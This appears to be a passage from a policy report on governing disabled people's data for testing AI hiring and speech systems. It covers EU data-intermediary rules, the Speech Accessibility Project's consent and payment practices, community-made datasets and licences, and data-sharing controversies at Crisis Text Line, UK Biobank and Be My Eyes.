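The proposal would make a small change that matters for disabled people by dropping the current Act's call for a consent form that people can print. Organisations would still have to provide electronic means of giving and withdrawing consent. They could also offer paper, a phone call or a meeting with a sign language interpreter, either voluntarily or because accessibility law required it.

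### EDRi's objection

European Digital Rights (EDRi) argues in *Improvements needed on the Data Acquis-related parts of the Digital Omnibus* that the proposal would open a "trust gap": people and small organisations would see an official label, assume strong protection and share data they would otherwise have withheld. EDRi adds that outsiders can check the legal separation of two companies more easily than the separation of two departments. It wants every intermediary to register, to keep well apart from any other business, and never to use the data it handles for its own purposes, such as targeting advertising or profiling people.

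The argument about departments is convincing. A subsidiary has its own accounts and directors, which people can look up. To verify that a vendor's data team does not pass recordings to its product team, an authority would have to inspect access logs and interview staff, and volunteers could not tell if it did so too rarely. EDRi also fears that dominant platforms will take over the role of intermediary. The gatekeeper condition partly addresses this, but it does not cover a speech or recruitment company that is large in its own market and has no gatekeeper designation.

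EDRi also criticises the Commission for not showing why so few organisations use the current system. This is a little unfair, since the Commission attributes it to cost. EDRi cites evidence that most data sharing happens outside the Act's mechanisms, but companies may avoid the register either because the rules are expensive to follow or because they never needed an intermediary. If they never needed one, looser rules will weaken the protection without producing many new services. Probably neither explanation fits a disability body, which is more likely to struggle to find volunteers and money than to pay for a separate legal entity.

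Compulsory registration of intermediaries would also do little for such a body if it belongs in the altruism category. EDRi's opposition to weakening the duties of altruism organisations is more useful for disability data. Records of who used the data, for what purpose and for what fee are easy to keep but hard to reconstruct later. Legislators could exempt small organisations from the longer yearly report but still require these records.

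### Where the negotiations stand

Parliament has published drafts but has no agreed position. In June 2026, its civil liberties and industry committees released a joint draft report. According to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026), it contains new rules on data intermediation and more oversight provisions for the Data Act. A draft opinion from the European Parliament's legal affairs committee (2026) is close to EDRi's position on several points. The committee accepts less complexity where appropriate, but wants to preserve the neutrality of intermediaries and strengthen registration, supervision, and safeguards on transparency and secondary uses of data.

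The member states seem closer to the Commission. A compromise text that the Council of the EU (2026) discussed in June appears to keep the Commission's reasoning that the intermediary rules are too strict and that the rulebook and consent form are unnecessary. The Czech government, in written comments to the Council, asked for standardised application forms for intermediaries. It also wanted to keep the current definition of a "data user", which covers only those with lawful access to the data and, for personal data, a right under the GDPR to use it.

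The Council had expected to settle its position on the Digital Omnibus at the end of June, but Germany and seven other member states asked for more time, according to *Digital Omnibus* (2026) by the Czech technology association AAVIT. Ambassadors considered a new compromise on 7 October but did not adopt it. On 21 October they agreed on a version with stronger protection for trade secrets. Rijo (2026), in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*, describes the agreed text, document 14756/26, as a 179-page document that rewrites parts of the GDPR, the Data Act and other laws. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it, according to Rudl (2026) in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, an article on a German digital policy news site.

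The public dispute has mostly been about cookies, trade secrets and the use of personal data to train AI, and EDRi complains that the data governance chapters have received far less scrutiny. This makes it easier for a change such as ending the yearly report to pass without much debate, particularly since it affects only a few small organisations.

Parliament needs its own position before it can start negotiating with the Council. Rijo counts more than 1,000 amendments in Parliament, and *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (Ströbele Romero, 2026) reported in early October that the camps were still far from agreement. Rudl expects Parliament's position in February 2027.

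The Data Governance Act applies in full until the two sides agree and the new law takes effect. Founders of a disability data body need not wait for the outcome, because the Commission's proposal keeps the first four conditions of Article 18 unchanged, and a non-profit that meets them now would also meet them under the proposal. It could also keep its own list of users and publish a yearly report, even if the new law no longer requires them.

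## Collecting the data and deciding who may use it

After choosing a legal form, founders still have to find people willing to record themselves, agree terms with them, and decide which companies may use the recordings. By the end of September 2025, about 2,000 people had sent recordings to the Speech Accessibility Project, which the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign leads with support from Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft. The project works under American law and is neither a trust nor a registered intermediary, but any body that collects sample data would face the same practical decisions.

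### Recruiting people who distrust research

The project began with people with Parkinson's disease in April 2023 and opened that November to people with Down syndrome, ALS or cerebral palsy and people who had had a stroke. The Speech Accessibility Project (2025) reports that potential participants didn't know about it or didn't trust it, and that some associated research with bad experiences. The team therefore worked through nearly 15 organisations that already served these groups, such as the Massachusetts Down Syndrome Congress. The partners put 4,500 people in touch with the project and enrolled nearly 2,000. They also advised on the recording procedure, and many of their employees acted as mentors, helping participants who got stuck.

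A mentor from a familiar charity is reassuring, but may be harder to refuse. The charity also risks its reputation if a company later uses the recordings in a way its members dislike.

The University of Illinois project can't enrol residents of Illinois, Texas or Washington because of state privacy laws. Illinois, for example, lets people sue companies that collect their voiceprints without written consent. These laws protect residents' privacy but also exclude them from the data, and a strict reading of the GDPR could exclude people in Europe too.

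### What people are paid

The Speech Accessibility Project pays participants $60 in Amazon gift codes after each 200 recorded samples, for a total of $180 after 600, according to its *Frequently asked questions*. Lingraphica's *Share Your Voice with the Speech Accessibility Project*, a recruiting page for people whose speech has been affected by a stroke, estimates that the work takes about seven hours, which comes to about $26 an hour. Someone who tires and stops after 150 samples earns nothing, so paying for each session would be fairer to people whose condition makes speaking exhausting.

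EDF fears that people's data will be taken without payment. It wants those who supply disability data to control it, be fairly compensated and help shape the technology. The Illinois project asks for consent and pays participants. Its payment comes close to fair compensation if that means a reasonable hourly rate, but not if it means a share of the data's value. Paying 2,000 people in full would cost $360,000, a trivial sum for five of the world's largest companies, which have all committed to using the data in their products.

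A royalty would be hard to calculate because nobody can say how much one voice adds to a speech recogniser. A holding body could instead bargain for a benefit contributors would notice, such as free use of the improved product. In the EU, a registered data altruism organisation could not normally pay even the $180.

### Consent from people with intellectual disabilities

Many people with Down syndrome have an intellectual disability, and a consent form written for a university ethics committee may be hard for them to understand. The UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities gives them legal capacity on an equal basis with others and requires states to provide the support they need to use it. In England, the Mental Capacity Act 2005 presumes that an adult can decide, and it treats each decision separately. A woman who can't manage her finances may still be able to decide whether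 to record sentences for a speech company. The body should begin by explaining the project to her, with help from someone she trusts, rather than asking her parents to sign.

The consent form for HeardAI, an American university's voice project, warns that voices are unique and that someone who knows the speaker may recognise her. Most people can understand this in plain words. The form also says that the project may license the samples to third parties and use them for voice synthesis and commercial products, which is much harder to explain. The body can make consent easier by asking for fewer permissions. If it runs the tests itself and never shares the recordings, it doesn't need to explain licensing.

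It also has to check that she has understood. Lingraphica asks on its page that stroke survivors be able to answer yes/no questions and follow basic instructions. That is enough to get through the recording sessions but not for consent, because some people with intellectual disabilities tend to say yes to whatever they are asked. A mentor could ask her to explain or show what will happen to the recording, and ask again at a later session.

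The project also pays caregivers up to $90, in three instalments, when the participant reaches 200, 400 and 600 samples. Caregivers deserve payment, but this arrangement gives them a reason to keep a reluctant participant going. The body could instead pay caregivers for their time whether or not the participant finishes, and have a mentor ask her in private if she wants to continue.

Some people can't consent even with good support. Leaving them all out would mean that nobody ever tests speech systems on voices like theirs. National law determines whether a guardian may consent for them, but a guardian's consent is a weak basis for sharing recordings of someone's voice with dozens of companies. It is easier to defend when the body runs the tests itself and stops as soon as the person seems unwilling.

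### What the labels include

A human annotator listens to every recording the Speech Accessibility Project releases. The project's *FAQ on using our data* says each recording comes with the prompt and a transcript of what the person actually said. Speech pathologists also rate some recordings for qualities such as intelligibility, breathiness and strain, and the project plans to have 15 rated recordings for each participant.

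The project doesn't release each participant's age, gender, race, ethnicity or region. This makes participants harder to identify, but it also prevents an outside tester from checking whether a recogniser works worse for women with Parkinson's disease than for men. A holding body could keep these details private and make the comparison for the tester. The project also withholds participants' survey answers about how their disability affects conversation, except as group totals, so companies receive a clinician's opinion of how well each speaker can be understood but not the speaker's own.

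### Who gets the recordings

The Speech Accessibility Project first shared recordings of 211 people with Parkinson's disease (Speech Accessibility Project, 2024). Later releases were larger, so studies from different years report different numbers of speakers. The current package contains 1,090 hours of speech from about 1,130 people, according to the project's *Conduct research through the project*. About 65 organisations use it.

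An applicant signs a data use agreement and sends the project team a one-page proposal. The team confirms receipt within a week and may take a few more weeks to complete the agreement. Users promise to protect the recordings from theft and not to try to identify participants. They may develop commercial products with the data but may not pass it to anyone who hasn't signed the agreement. European universities license speech to companies in a similar way. The Language Bank's *General Terms of Speech Material Use (commercial use)*, for instance, form part of the University of Helsinki's agreements with companies that want recordings from Donate Speech, a Finnish collection that isn't about disability.

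A vendor of interview software could apply to the Illinois project to test whether its product transcribes people with cerebral palsy accurately, or to train its scoring model on their voices. Someone who answered the prompt "How would you spend a rainy day?" to improve voice assistants may have views on both uses. The university's ethics board approved the collection procedures, and disability organisations review the consent process and give feedback, but the project team receives the proposals. The FAQ doesn't list approving uses among the community partners' tasks.

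If a participant withdraws, the project emails its users and tells them to delete that person's recordings, which it can do only because it knows who its users are. The GDPR similarly requires a controller that erases someone's data to tell everyone who received it, unless that is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. Neither notice removes a person's voice from a model that a company has already trained. Consent forms should say so, because people have far more control if they withdraw early.

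### How much speech recognition has improved

Until 2023 the largest public English collection suitable for this research had 22 hours of speech from 16 people. The larger dataset has measurably improved speech recognition. *The Interspeech 2025 Speech Accessibility Project Challenge* (Zheng, Phukon and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition that used about 415 hours of speech from 524 people. The organisers' baseline, an off-the-shelf model from OpenAI, had a word error rate of 17.82% on speakers and sentences that were not in the training data. Twelve of the 22 teams did better, and the winner's error rate was 8.11%. Staff from all five corporate funders co-wrote the paper, which does not name the teams.

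People with Parkinson's disease supplied 73% of the training speech but did not gain the most. The five best systems had an average error rate of 10.06% on their speech, down from the baseline's 17.09%. For people with ALS, the rate fell from 16.88% to 7.36%. Zheng and colleagues suggest that the test speakers with ALS may have sounded more alike.

According to the Speech Accessibility Project (2025), Microsoft, one of its funders, reported accuracy gains of 18% to 60% on its Azure speech service, depending on the speaker's disability. Without the original error rates, these percentages don't show whether the service is now good enough to rely on.

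The Speech Accessibility Project (2026) announced in August that its second competition had won one of 16 places in the competition track of NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The entry by Nguyen and colleagues halved the organisers' character error rate and got 11.69% of words wrong on the first hidden test set, against 21.53% for the baseline. They also grouped 124 new speakers by how badly an untrained recogniser transcribed their speech, and compared a publicly available model before and after training on the project's data. On sentences that weren't in the training data, character errors fell from 2.4% to 1.9% for the speakers who were easiest to understand and from 51.9% to 30.6% for the hardest. Training removed the largest share of errors for the people who needed it most, but a system that gets nearly a third of characters wrong would still garble their answers in a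 job interview.

Companies achieved these gains by training on the recordings. The data holder also needs to withhold some speakers' recordings from the companies, or it won't be able to test their products fairly.

### Datasets made by people who stammer

StammerTalk, a grassroots community of Chinese-speaking people who stammer, collected about 50 hours of Mandarin speech. The recordings include conversation because people who read prompts into a microphone don't stammer as they do when talking to someone. *I Want to Publicize My Stutter* (Li and Wu) presents this as a new model in which a disability community runs the data collection, whereas researchers usually treat such communities as subjects or leave them out. Li and Wu both work at AImpower, an American non-profit that works with people who stammer, so their account is sympathetic. Members of StammerTalk then published the collection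 with AImpower, several universities and the speech company AIShell, as *AS-70* (Gong, Xue and colleagues, 2024) describes.

StammerTalk hired professional annotators, and one of its volunteers reviewed their transcripts. The community insisted that the transcripts keep every repetition and "hmm", so that speech systems would not learn to erase them. Captioning systems often remove stammered speech by default, according to *Cripping AI*. For *Disability-First AI Dataset Annotation* (2026), researchers went further and wrote their labelling guidelines with people who stammer.

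In the Illinois competition, the organisers instead prepared one transcript with the interruptions and another without them, and scored each system against whichever gave it the better result. A system that deletes every stammer can therefore score as well as one that prints them all. That is reasonable if the aim is to capture what people mean, but it lets the company decide whether to delete the stammers.

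A community-led collection probably earns more trust than a corporate one, but it too will miss people who hide their stammer.

AImpower also planned about 50 hours of English recordings with money from the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, according to *Stuttering advocates data insights* (2025). *Company seeks stammering samples to train AI*, a notice from the British stammering charity STAMMA, advertised £35 for a one-hour video session, a higher hourly rate than the Illinois project's. STAMMA told readers that it was not connected to the work and that they would take part at their own risk.

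AImpower has since joined the larger project, and explained its decision in the Speech Accessibility Project's *Project partnering with AImpower.org to recruit people who stutter* (2025) by quoting the disability movement's motto "Nothing About Us Without Us". The Speech Accessibility Project (2026) began recruiting adults who stammer through AImpower in May, and deaf and hard-of-hearing adults through Gallaudet University. AImpower calls itself "the intermediary between the stuttering community and the researchers and developers" and says its main role is advocacy. It has some leverage because the project needs its help to find people. But an advocate can only object to a proposed use, and would need a vote or a contractual veto to stop it.

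Communities in different places may also want different rules. For *Govern With, Not For*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) interviewed stammering advocates and surveyed people who stammer in China and the United States about how such data should be collected, used and governed. A body that plans to record people in several countries could do the same before writing its consent form.

### Three organisations write their own licences

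Some groups have no institution to hold their data and no money to create one. *Terms of Care* (Choksi, Huda and colleagues, 2026), published in November, tested whether a licence could help them. The researchers worked with three disability organisations that represent people with dwarfism or people with visual impairments. Each had assembled 400 annotated photographs of its community, to show AI image generators what good representation looks like, and had agreed to make them openly available. The organisations were paid for their time. Three of the five researchers work at Microsoft, which has a commercial interest in such images.

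The danger is real. People have used image generators to create fictitious influencers with Down syndrome who sell sexual content.

The researchers first interviewed each organisation's project lead for about 90 minutes. Past incidents had shaped how the organisations handled data. In Kenya, a contractor had bypassed an organisation for people with visual impairments and contacted children's families directly, which confused the parents. The organisation now requires its members to take training on data rights. After an American organisation for people with dwarfism publicly supported Black Lives Matter, members complained, and some of them ended up on probation. The organisation's leaders have since been cautious about divisive subjects, including sharing data for AI.

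The third organisation usually asks for consent in WhatsApp groups, where everyone can see who agrees. Its members seem comfortable with this, and the practice makes the leaders' requests visible to all. But anyone who wants to refuse must do so in front of the group or stay silent. A body in the EU could hardly treat such consent as freely given.

All three leads then attended a 90-minute webinar on copyright, open licences and Hugging Face, a website where developers share datasets and models. One exercise was to imagine their photographs as a library and write the rules for borrowing. In separate one-hour sessions, each lead filled in a worksheet that Choksi and colleagues had built from Creative Commons licences, which are standard forms for permitting reuse of creative work. The leads chose between CC0, which allows any use without credit, and CC BY-SA, which requires users to give credit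 and share any adaptations on the same terms. They could then add clauses on credit, permitted uses, prohibited uses, sharing and community values. All three chose CC BY-SA because they associated it with ownership and control.

The added clauses differed a good deal:

| Organisation | Allowed | Prohibited |
|---|---|---|
| Kenyan, visual impairments | Research, AI training and testing, accessibility work, socially beneficial products | Remixing or modifying the photographs, pornography, surveillance, use without credit |
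| The organisation that uses WhatsApp | Media, research, education and AI development, with commercial use under consideration | Facial recognition, military and police use, discriminatory profiling, re-identifying people |
| American, dwarfism | Fair inclusion in depictions of disability and diversity | Use by the media or for-profit firms, and any pharmaceutical or entertainment use |

The Kenyan lead might have accepted photographs in a newspaper but opposed their circulation on social media, where people had turned pictures of disabled people into jokes. The American organisation has long refused to let companies use its material to market treatments for dwarfism, and its licence includes the words "we do not wish to be altered or changed". Its ban on entertainment covers wrestling, circus acts and costumed characters that demean people with dwarfism. A generic licence, or one written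 by a software company's lawyer, would probably have omitted these points.

### Whether anyone can enforce them

The leads doubted that users would obey the licence terms. The Kenyan lead asked whether the terms were "just suggestions in the hope" that people would respect them, and whether the organisation or Hugging Face would have to watch for breaches. The American lead shared this worry, but was somewhat reassured by believing that Hugging Face's users already know about licences. All three leads said the exercise had improved their understanding of data governance, but the study ended before anyone could see whether the licences worked.

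The texts may also be hard to enforce because they conflict with the licence they build on. CC BY-SA allows commercial use and adaptation, so the American ban on for-profit firms and the Kenyan ban on remixing both contradict it. A company accused of a breach could cite the standard licence text in its defence. The Kenyan licence also allows AI training but not modification, and a developer could argue that an image generator trained on the photographs doesn't modify any of them.

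Copyright is also poorly suited to protecting the people in a picture, since it normally belongs to the photographer. In the EU, research organisations may copy works they can lawfully access for computer analysis, even if a contract forbids it. The organisation holding the pictures would then have to rely on data protection law, which does protect the person pictured.

Choksi and colleagues accept that a licence is only one part of governing data, but they argue that a small organisation can use one now, whereas data trusts and cooperatives need legal help, staff, and members who know their rights. They want websites that host datasets to guide people through writing a licence, log who downloads the data and handle requests to take material down. These websites would then do some of the work of a holding body.

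### When a licence is enough

A licence can be enough when people are content for the material to be public, the licence can list the acceptable uses in advance, and removing a copy would repair most of the harm. Photographs that adults chose to show how they want the world to see them come close to meeting these conditions. Even then, the organisation should tell people that it can't recall a copy once someone has downloaded it, and that Creative Commons licences are irrevocable.

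Voice recordings need more than a licence, because people must be able to withdraw them. The Illinois project's agreement is a kind of licence, but the project also has a team that checks applicants, knows all 65 users and can write to them. Requests to test interview software also need someone to judge them and negotiate conditions with the vendor, which a licence fixed in advance doesn't provide. Disability status labels can't be released under an open licence, because a single leak could tell an employer who has a disability.

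Someone therefore has to decide, and leaving it to a disabled people's organisation doesn't settle whose views within it count. In the *Terms of Care* study, one person from each organisation made the licensing choices, and Choksi and colleagues say future work could involve wider deliberation. The American organisation's board takes major decisions by majority vote, but members from long-established families have extra influence. Its conference committee also moved registration data to a system the board couldn't access. Members who would welcome medical research on dwarfism may disagree with the ban on pharmaceutical use.

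Newman-Griffis and colleagues want disabled people in the leadership of the institutions that develop and oversee AI, as well as on advisory boards. For a collection like the one in Illinois, that would mean a panel that can refuse a use. People with the recorded conditions should hold most of the seats. They should include people with severe impairments, because an average result would hide how well a system works for them. The panel would also need a speech engineer and a data protection lawyer, who could advise without voting. It should publish its decisions with reasons, and members with an interest in an applicant should withdraw from decisions about that applicant. According to Newman-Griffis and colleagues, disabled leaders already do much of the work of making institutions accessible, so the body should pay panel members and cover the cost of interpreters, personal assistants and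 extra time to read proposals. One-page proposals in plain language would suit the panel, but members need the right to ask for more information.

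## Keeping the holding body apart from commercial use and paying for it

A panel of disabled people will find it hard to refuse a company that pays for its meetings. Companies own most of the systems that need testing and have most of the money for testing them. To achieve the separation that Binns and Kirkham wanted, founders can put the data in a legal entity that no software company owns, limit the purposes for which anyone may use it, find income elsewhere, and stop companies from keeping copies, though each of these measures can fail.

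### A helpline and its software company

Crisis Text Line is an American non-profit whose volunteers answer text messages from people in distress, often about suicide, depression or anorexia. It raised $7 million in grants in 2015 (Fortune, 2015). The lead donors were the Knight Foundation and Omidyar Network, which is the foundation and investment fund of eBay's founder.

Crisis Text Line's founder, Nancy Lublin, later proposed selling companies training in difficult conversations. danah boyd, a founding member of the board, describes the decision in *Crisis Text Line, from my perspective* (2022). The directors had already refused to sell data, including to insurers. They considered running the training themselves but feared it would distract the helpline, so they let Lublin start a separate for-profit company, Loris.ai, and kept a large share in it and the right to a board seat. Loris would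 get controlled access to conversations stripped of identifying details, and could use them only to build training that would improve mental health more broadly. According to Reierson, a critic who examined the public records, Loris was formed on 16 November 2017 and had a licence to the data by 10 January 2018.

The two organisations would have met the EU's requirement that an intermediary be a separate legal person. But Crisis Text Line's *What is Loris.ai?* said that the non-profit was Loris's majority shareholder and that both had the same founder and chief executive. The same person therefore led the organisation that held the data and the company that wanted it, and the non-profit would profit if Loris did well. boyd recalls that some directors saw the stake as a way to reduce financial risk. Omidyar Network also invested in Loris, as Crisis Text Line's present chief executive discloses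 in a letter to a medical journal (Trujillo (2025), in *Response From Crisis Text Line*). A major donor therefore had money in the company receiving the data, though this is not evidence that Omidyar pressed for the data deal.

The limit on purpose did not work well either. BBC's *Mental health helpline ends data-sharing relationship* reports that Loris used the conversations to develop AI that helps customer service agents understand the mood of a chat. Trujillo describes the aim as reducing stress for customers and employees. A director who voted for better mental health could accept that description, but someone who texted the helpline about suicide might not.

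The terms of service allowed the sharing, and texters could send a codeword to have their data deleted. boyd knew that nobody in crisis reads such terms, and writes that accepting them is not consent. EPIC, an American privacy group, argued that commercial use of these messages crosses an ethical line no matter how carefully someone removes the names.

Politico reported the arrangement in January 2022. On 31 January, Crisis Text Line announced in *An Update on Data Privacy, Our Community and Our Service* (2022) that it had ended the sharing and had asked Loris to delete the data. It said Loris had not accessed any since the beginning of 2020. The board had frozen the agreement during an internal crisis but put off deciding whether to end it. boyd, who chaired the board for part of that time, now regrets voting for Loris.

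A holding body could avoid much of this by adopting stricter rules than corporate law requires. Unlike Crisis Text Line, it would own no shares in a company that uses its data, share no directors or managers with one, and exclude anyone with a financial interest from decisions about access.

### Health research for insurers

UK Biobank, the British charity that holds health data from half a million volunteers, lets universities and companies use it for health-related research in the public interest. *Health data donated for medical research shared with insurance firms* (Das, The Observer, November 2023) reported that UK Biobank had opened its database to the insurance sector several times between 2020 and 2023, despite a pledge not to. The users were consultancies and technology firms building tools to help insurers predict a person's risk of chronic disease.

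In Digital Health's *UK Biobank denies sharing health data without volunteers' knowledge* (2023), the charity's chief executive, Rory Collins, argued that the data were de-identified, that participants had consented to commercial research, and that the insurance projects were health research in the public interest. Metcalf and Sadowski, in *Asserting the public interest in health data*, dispute the first and third points. They argue that insurers study a population to find new categories of risk, then apply those categories to people who never took part. Removing names protects participants from being recognised, but it does not protect people who later fall into a category that the participants' data helped to define. They also cite surveys in which the British public accepted company access to health data mainly when it clearly benefited many people.

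Suppose an insurer's contractor used recordings of people with Parkinson's disease to build a model that detects early signs of the disease in a phone call. No volunteer would be identifiable, but callers who had never given a recording might pay more for insurance. They would find it very hard to trace the higher price to the dataset.

"Public interest" was too vague to settle the matter, and the organisation that interpreted it also wanted many researchers to use its data. UK Biobank had been more definite about tobacco. It once said on its website, as quoted by Metcalf and Sadowski, that it was "virtually impossible" to imagine approving an application from the industry. A holding body could exclude insurers just as plainly, but the rule would have to cover work done on their behalf, since a ban on insurance companies alone would have missed the consultancies in Das's report.

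### Copies that stay behind

In April 2026 an anonymous researcher told UK Biobank that someone was offering its data for sale on Xianyu, a Chinese consumer marketplace. UK Biobank (2026) describes three listings, which its oversight committee linked to approved projects at Chinese hospitals. In one case, a postgraduate who was not registered on the project had used a colleague's login. The data did not include names. Alibaba removed the listings, and UK Biobank believes nobody bought the data.

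From 2024 most researchers could use the data only on UK Biobank's own online platform, but nobody checked the files they exported as results. Before then they could download the data and had to delete it when their project ended. About 700 institutions whose contracts have expired have not confirmed deleting it. A promise to delete data is therefore of limited use unless the holding body has the staff to check that it was kept.

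Deleting data also doesn't remove models trained on it, and UK Biobank's committee warns that someone might be able to prompt such a model into reproducing participants' data. So a contract that forbids a vendor to keep recordings should also specify what happens to any models the vendor trained on them.

### What Be My Eyes told its users

Be My Eyes runs an app that connects blind and low-vision people with sighted volunteers by live video, most often for help telling products apart or reading instructions. In July 2024, when it had more than 650,000 blind users, the company announced that it would supply video to organisations training AI models (Be My Eyes, 2024). It feared that models developed without such data would be biased against blind people.

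The day before, its blind founder had emailed users about the plan and given each a personal link for opting out, adding "we hope you will not opt out" (Wiberg, 2024, *An Important Message for All Users of the Be My Eyes App*). Opting out covered past, present and future videos and did not affect access to the service. He also told them that existing terms already allowed the company to share photos and video for AI training. Under the new policy, the company would not share photos except in tests of new models for which users would sign a separate agreement.

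In October Be My Eyes (2024) named Microsoft as the first recipient. Microsoft's *Disability data* (2024) says the videos show the objects, lighting and framing typical of blind people's lives. Be My Eyes would remove personal information from the metadata, and Microsoft could use the videos only for training, not for marketing. The July principles also require partners to delete the data after training and forbid them to pass it to unaffiliated companies. The blind members of the board have the final say over such deals and could veto the policy itself.

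Be My Eyes treated its users much better than Crisis Text Line treated its texters. It told them beforehand, in plain language, and they lost nothing by refusing. But anyone who missed the email was included. In the EU, silence would not count as explicit consent to the use of health data, and a video from a blind person's account probably is health data. The email did not name Microsoft, and the opt-out did not let users accept one company and refuse another. When Be My Eyes later made an agreement with Meta, it pointed users to the same opt-out.

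Cleaning the metadata also does not change the picture or sound. A video in which someone asks a volunteer to read a medicine label may show the label, and it contains the volunteer's voice.

Be My Eyes was never separate from commerce, and its users relied on a veto and a contract for protection. These protections can work as long as the company honours them, but the company decides what to offer and keeps whatever it earns. A holding body could adopt the blind directors' veto and ask for consent to each kind of use instead of offering an opt-out.

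### When a government wants the data

Keeping the holding body separate from companies does not protect the data from the state. In April 2025 Jay Bhattacharya, director of the US National Institutes of Health, presented a plan to study autism using private records from pharmacy chains, hospitals and smartwatches, according to Michigan Public's *NIH autism study will pull from private medical records* (2025). HealthDay described a new registry of autistic people that would feed into the study's database. Advocates for autistic people objected on privacy grounds, Axios' *What to know about RFK Jr.'s autism registry plan* (2025) reports. Within days the health department said "We are not creating an autism registry", according to Fierce Healthcare's *CMS and NIH launch autism research project using Medicare and Medicaid data*.

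On 7 May the department announced a research platform that would start with people who had an autism diagnosis and were enrolled in Medicare or Medicaid, the main public health insurance programmes (HHS's *NIH, CMS Partner to Advance Understanding of Autism* (2025)). Such a project needs records of who is autistic, and in this case doctors had entered the diagnoses so that the insurer would pay for care.

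As a safeguard, the plan would let outside researchers use the records but not download them, HealthDay reported. That guards against the kind of leak UK Biobank suffered, but it does not restrict the government, which runs the platform. In September 2025, US Senator Lujan raised concerns about privacy and oversight in *Letter to HHS on Autism Data Science Initiative from Senator Lujan* (2025). The University of Michigan (2026) reports that the agency behind Medicare and Medicaid has expanded its data sharing with private companies, and that data agreements with law enforcement agencies have added to fears of surveillance among autistic people. It does not report that police have used the platform's records.

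A holding body outside government can turn down an informal request but has to obey a valid court order. Be My Eyes had kept encrypted images partly to comply with requests from law enforcement, and in 2024 it promised to set a date for deleting them automatically. The surest protection is to hold little data, so a body could delete status labels soon after each audit. It could also tell people beforehand that a court might order it to disclose their labels. The public supervision that Binns and Kirkham wanted would not necessarily add to the risk, because a supervisor can check who used the data without seeing the identities of the people it describes.

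### Where the money could come from

Grants from governments and foundations leave the body free to publish bad results about any company, but funders have aims of their own. UK Biobank wrote its access policy to meet its funders' requirements, and in 2019 the head of the Medical Research Council, a public funder, attended a meeting in Beijing to encourage Chinese researchers to use the data. Wellcome, a charitable foundation, gave £20 million for the online platform. Funders like datasets to be widely used, which is reasonable for medical research but could push a small disability body to approve too many requests. Grants also run out, and boyd recalls that foundation staff always want the organisations they support to find other income.

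A body that charges vendors for copies of its recordings earns more by releasing more copies, whereas one that charges for tests earns the same while keeping the recordings to itself. Companies may be willing to pay for either. Jennifer King argues in Stanford HAI's *Advancing the Case for Data Intermediaries* (2022) that they want high-quality data that does not put them in breach of data protection law. Suppose a body costs €500,000 a year to run, enough for a handful of staff and payments to volunteers. If each of the 65 or so organisations now using the Speech Accessibility Project's recordings bought one test a year, the price would be about €7,700, which most software companies could easily afford.

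A vendor that dislikes its result may not pay for another test, which could push the holding body towards favourable results. The body can reduce that pressure by setting one public price, taking payment before the test, and publishing every result. Vendors would then have less reason to volunteer for testing, unless employers or regulators began to ask for the results.

Donations can come with privileges. Four companies helped pay to sequence the genomes of UK Biobank's participants and could use its new platform from late 2020, while other researchers waited until September 2021. Early access may be a fair return for funding the sequencing, but a speech company with early access to test recordings could tune its product to them. The Speech Accessibility Project has five rival technology companies as funders, so no single one can threaten to close it, though all five have an interest in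 their own products doing well. A holding body could accept unconditional gifts, publish them, and limit any one company to a small share of its income.

Member dues tie the body most closely to the people whose data it holds, but they raise little money and make those people pay to find out whether other people's software discriminates against them. If the 300 people in the imagined stammering trust each paid €20 a year, the trust would have €6,000 a year, which might cover a few panel meetings.

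### Whether strict separation starves the body

Crisis Text Line's directors had a free service to fund when they allowed commercial use of texters' data. According to boyd, large technology companies were sending people to the service while giving it little or no money. Founders of a holding body could also have to decide whether to accept commercial funding. If they refuse company money, shares in spin-offs and data licences, they may have too little money to do the work, which creates its own dangers. UK Biobank estimates that checking by hand every file researchers take out of its platform would need more than 80 full-time staff, and it has closed the platform until checks are in place. The European Commission also blames strict separation rules for the financial troubles of data intermediaries. If the holding body closes, vendors will either test on whatever recordings they can find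 or not test at all.

That is a good reason to take money from companies, but a poor reason to give them data or a share in decisions. A body can charge a vendor for a test without owning any part of the vendor or letting it keep a recording. Crisis Text Line loosened this separation and, according to Trujillo, made no financial gain from Loris. Another such venture might succeed, but the helpline has continued without Loris and had supported nearly 10 million conversations by January 2025.

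A testing body would not need UK Biobank's budget either. When UK Biobank closed its platform, it had to email more than 28,000 researchers, any of whom might export files. A body that runs the tests itself and releases only error rates has far fewer files to check.

The evidence is mixed on whether a scandal would drive volunteers away, as supporters of strict separation often argue. UK Biobank wrote to about 425,000 participants about the Chinese listings, and by 22 May 2026 only 158 had confirmed they were withdrawing and 109 more were undecided. The reporting on insurers led to 31 withdrawals. But these participants had given their data years ago and had to act to leave. A new body has to persuade people to join, and some of the people the Speech Accessibility Project approached already distrusted research. Withdrawals would also do more harm to a collection with only 30 people in a group.

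Fees are least likely to cover audits of real hiring decisions. A vendor may pay to learn how its product handles stammered speech before release, but few employers will pay an outsider to collect evidence that they discriminated. Public money suits these audits better. It could come as a grant or through a levy that a regulator collects from all providers of high-risk systems and passes on, so that no company chooses who audits it.

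## Testing a system before release without handing over the data

A vendor may be able to find out how its interview software treats people who stammer without receiving their recordings. Suppose a holding body has recorded mock interviews with 300 people who stammer and 300 who don't, all answering the same questions. Human interviewers have rated transcripts of the answers with the stammering removed. The body can run the software on the recordings and compare its scores for answers that the interviewers rated equally good. If the people who stammer get lower scores, the software is marking them down for stammering.

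The body could send the vendor a copy of the recordings, let the vendor's staff work on the body's own computers, or run the software itself and report the scores.

### Sending the vendor a copy

1. The vendor signs a contract that limits what it may do with the recordings and sets a date for deleting them.
2. The body sends the recordings, the transcripts and the interviewers' ratings.
3. The vendor runs its software on its own computers and calculates the gap between the two groups.
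4. The vendor reports the gap to the body and deletes its copy.

If the body holding the recordings sends them to the vendor for testing, the vendor's engineers can hear every voice, and nobody outside the company sees the model. The body learns only what the vendor reports, so it can't tell whether the vendor tested the version it sells, or tried several and reported the best. A thief or a careless employee could leak the recordings. The body may also be unable to confirm that the vendor deleted them. UK Biobank still doesn't know whether hundreds of institutions deleted their copies of its data. If an engineer adds the recordings to the training data, later tests on them will be of little use.

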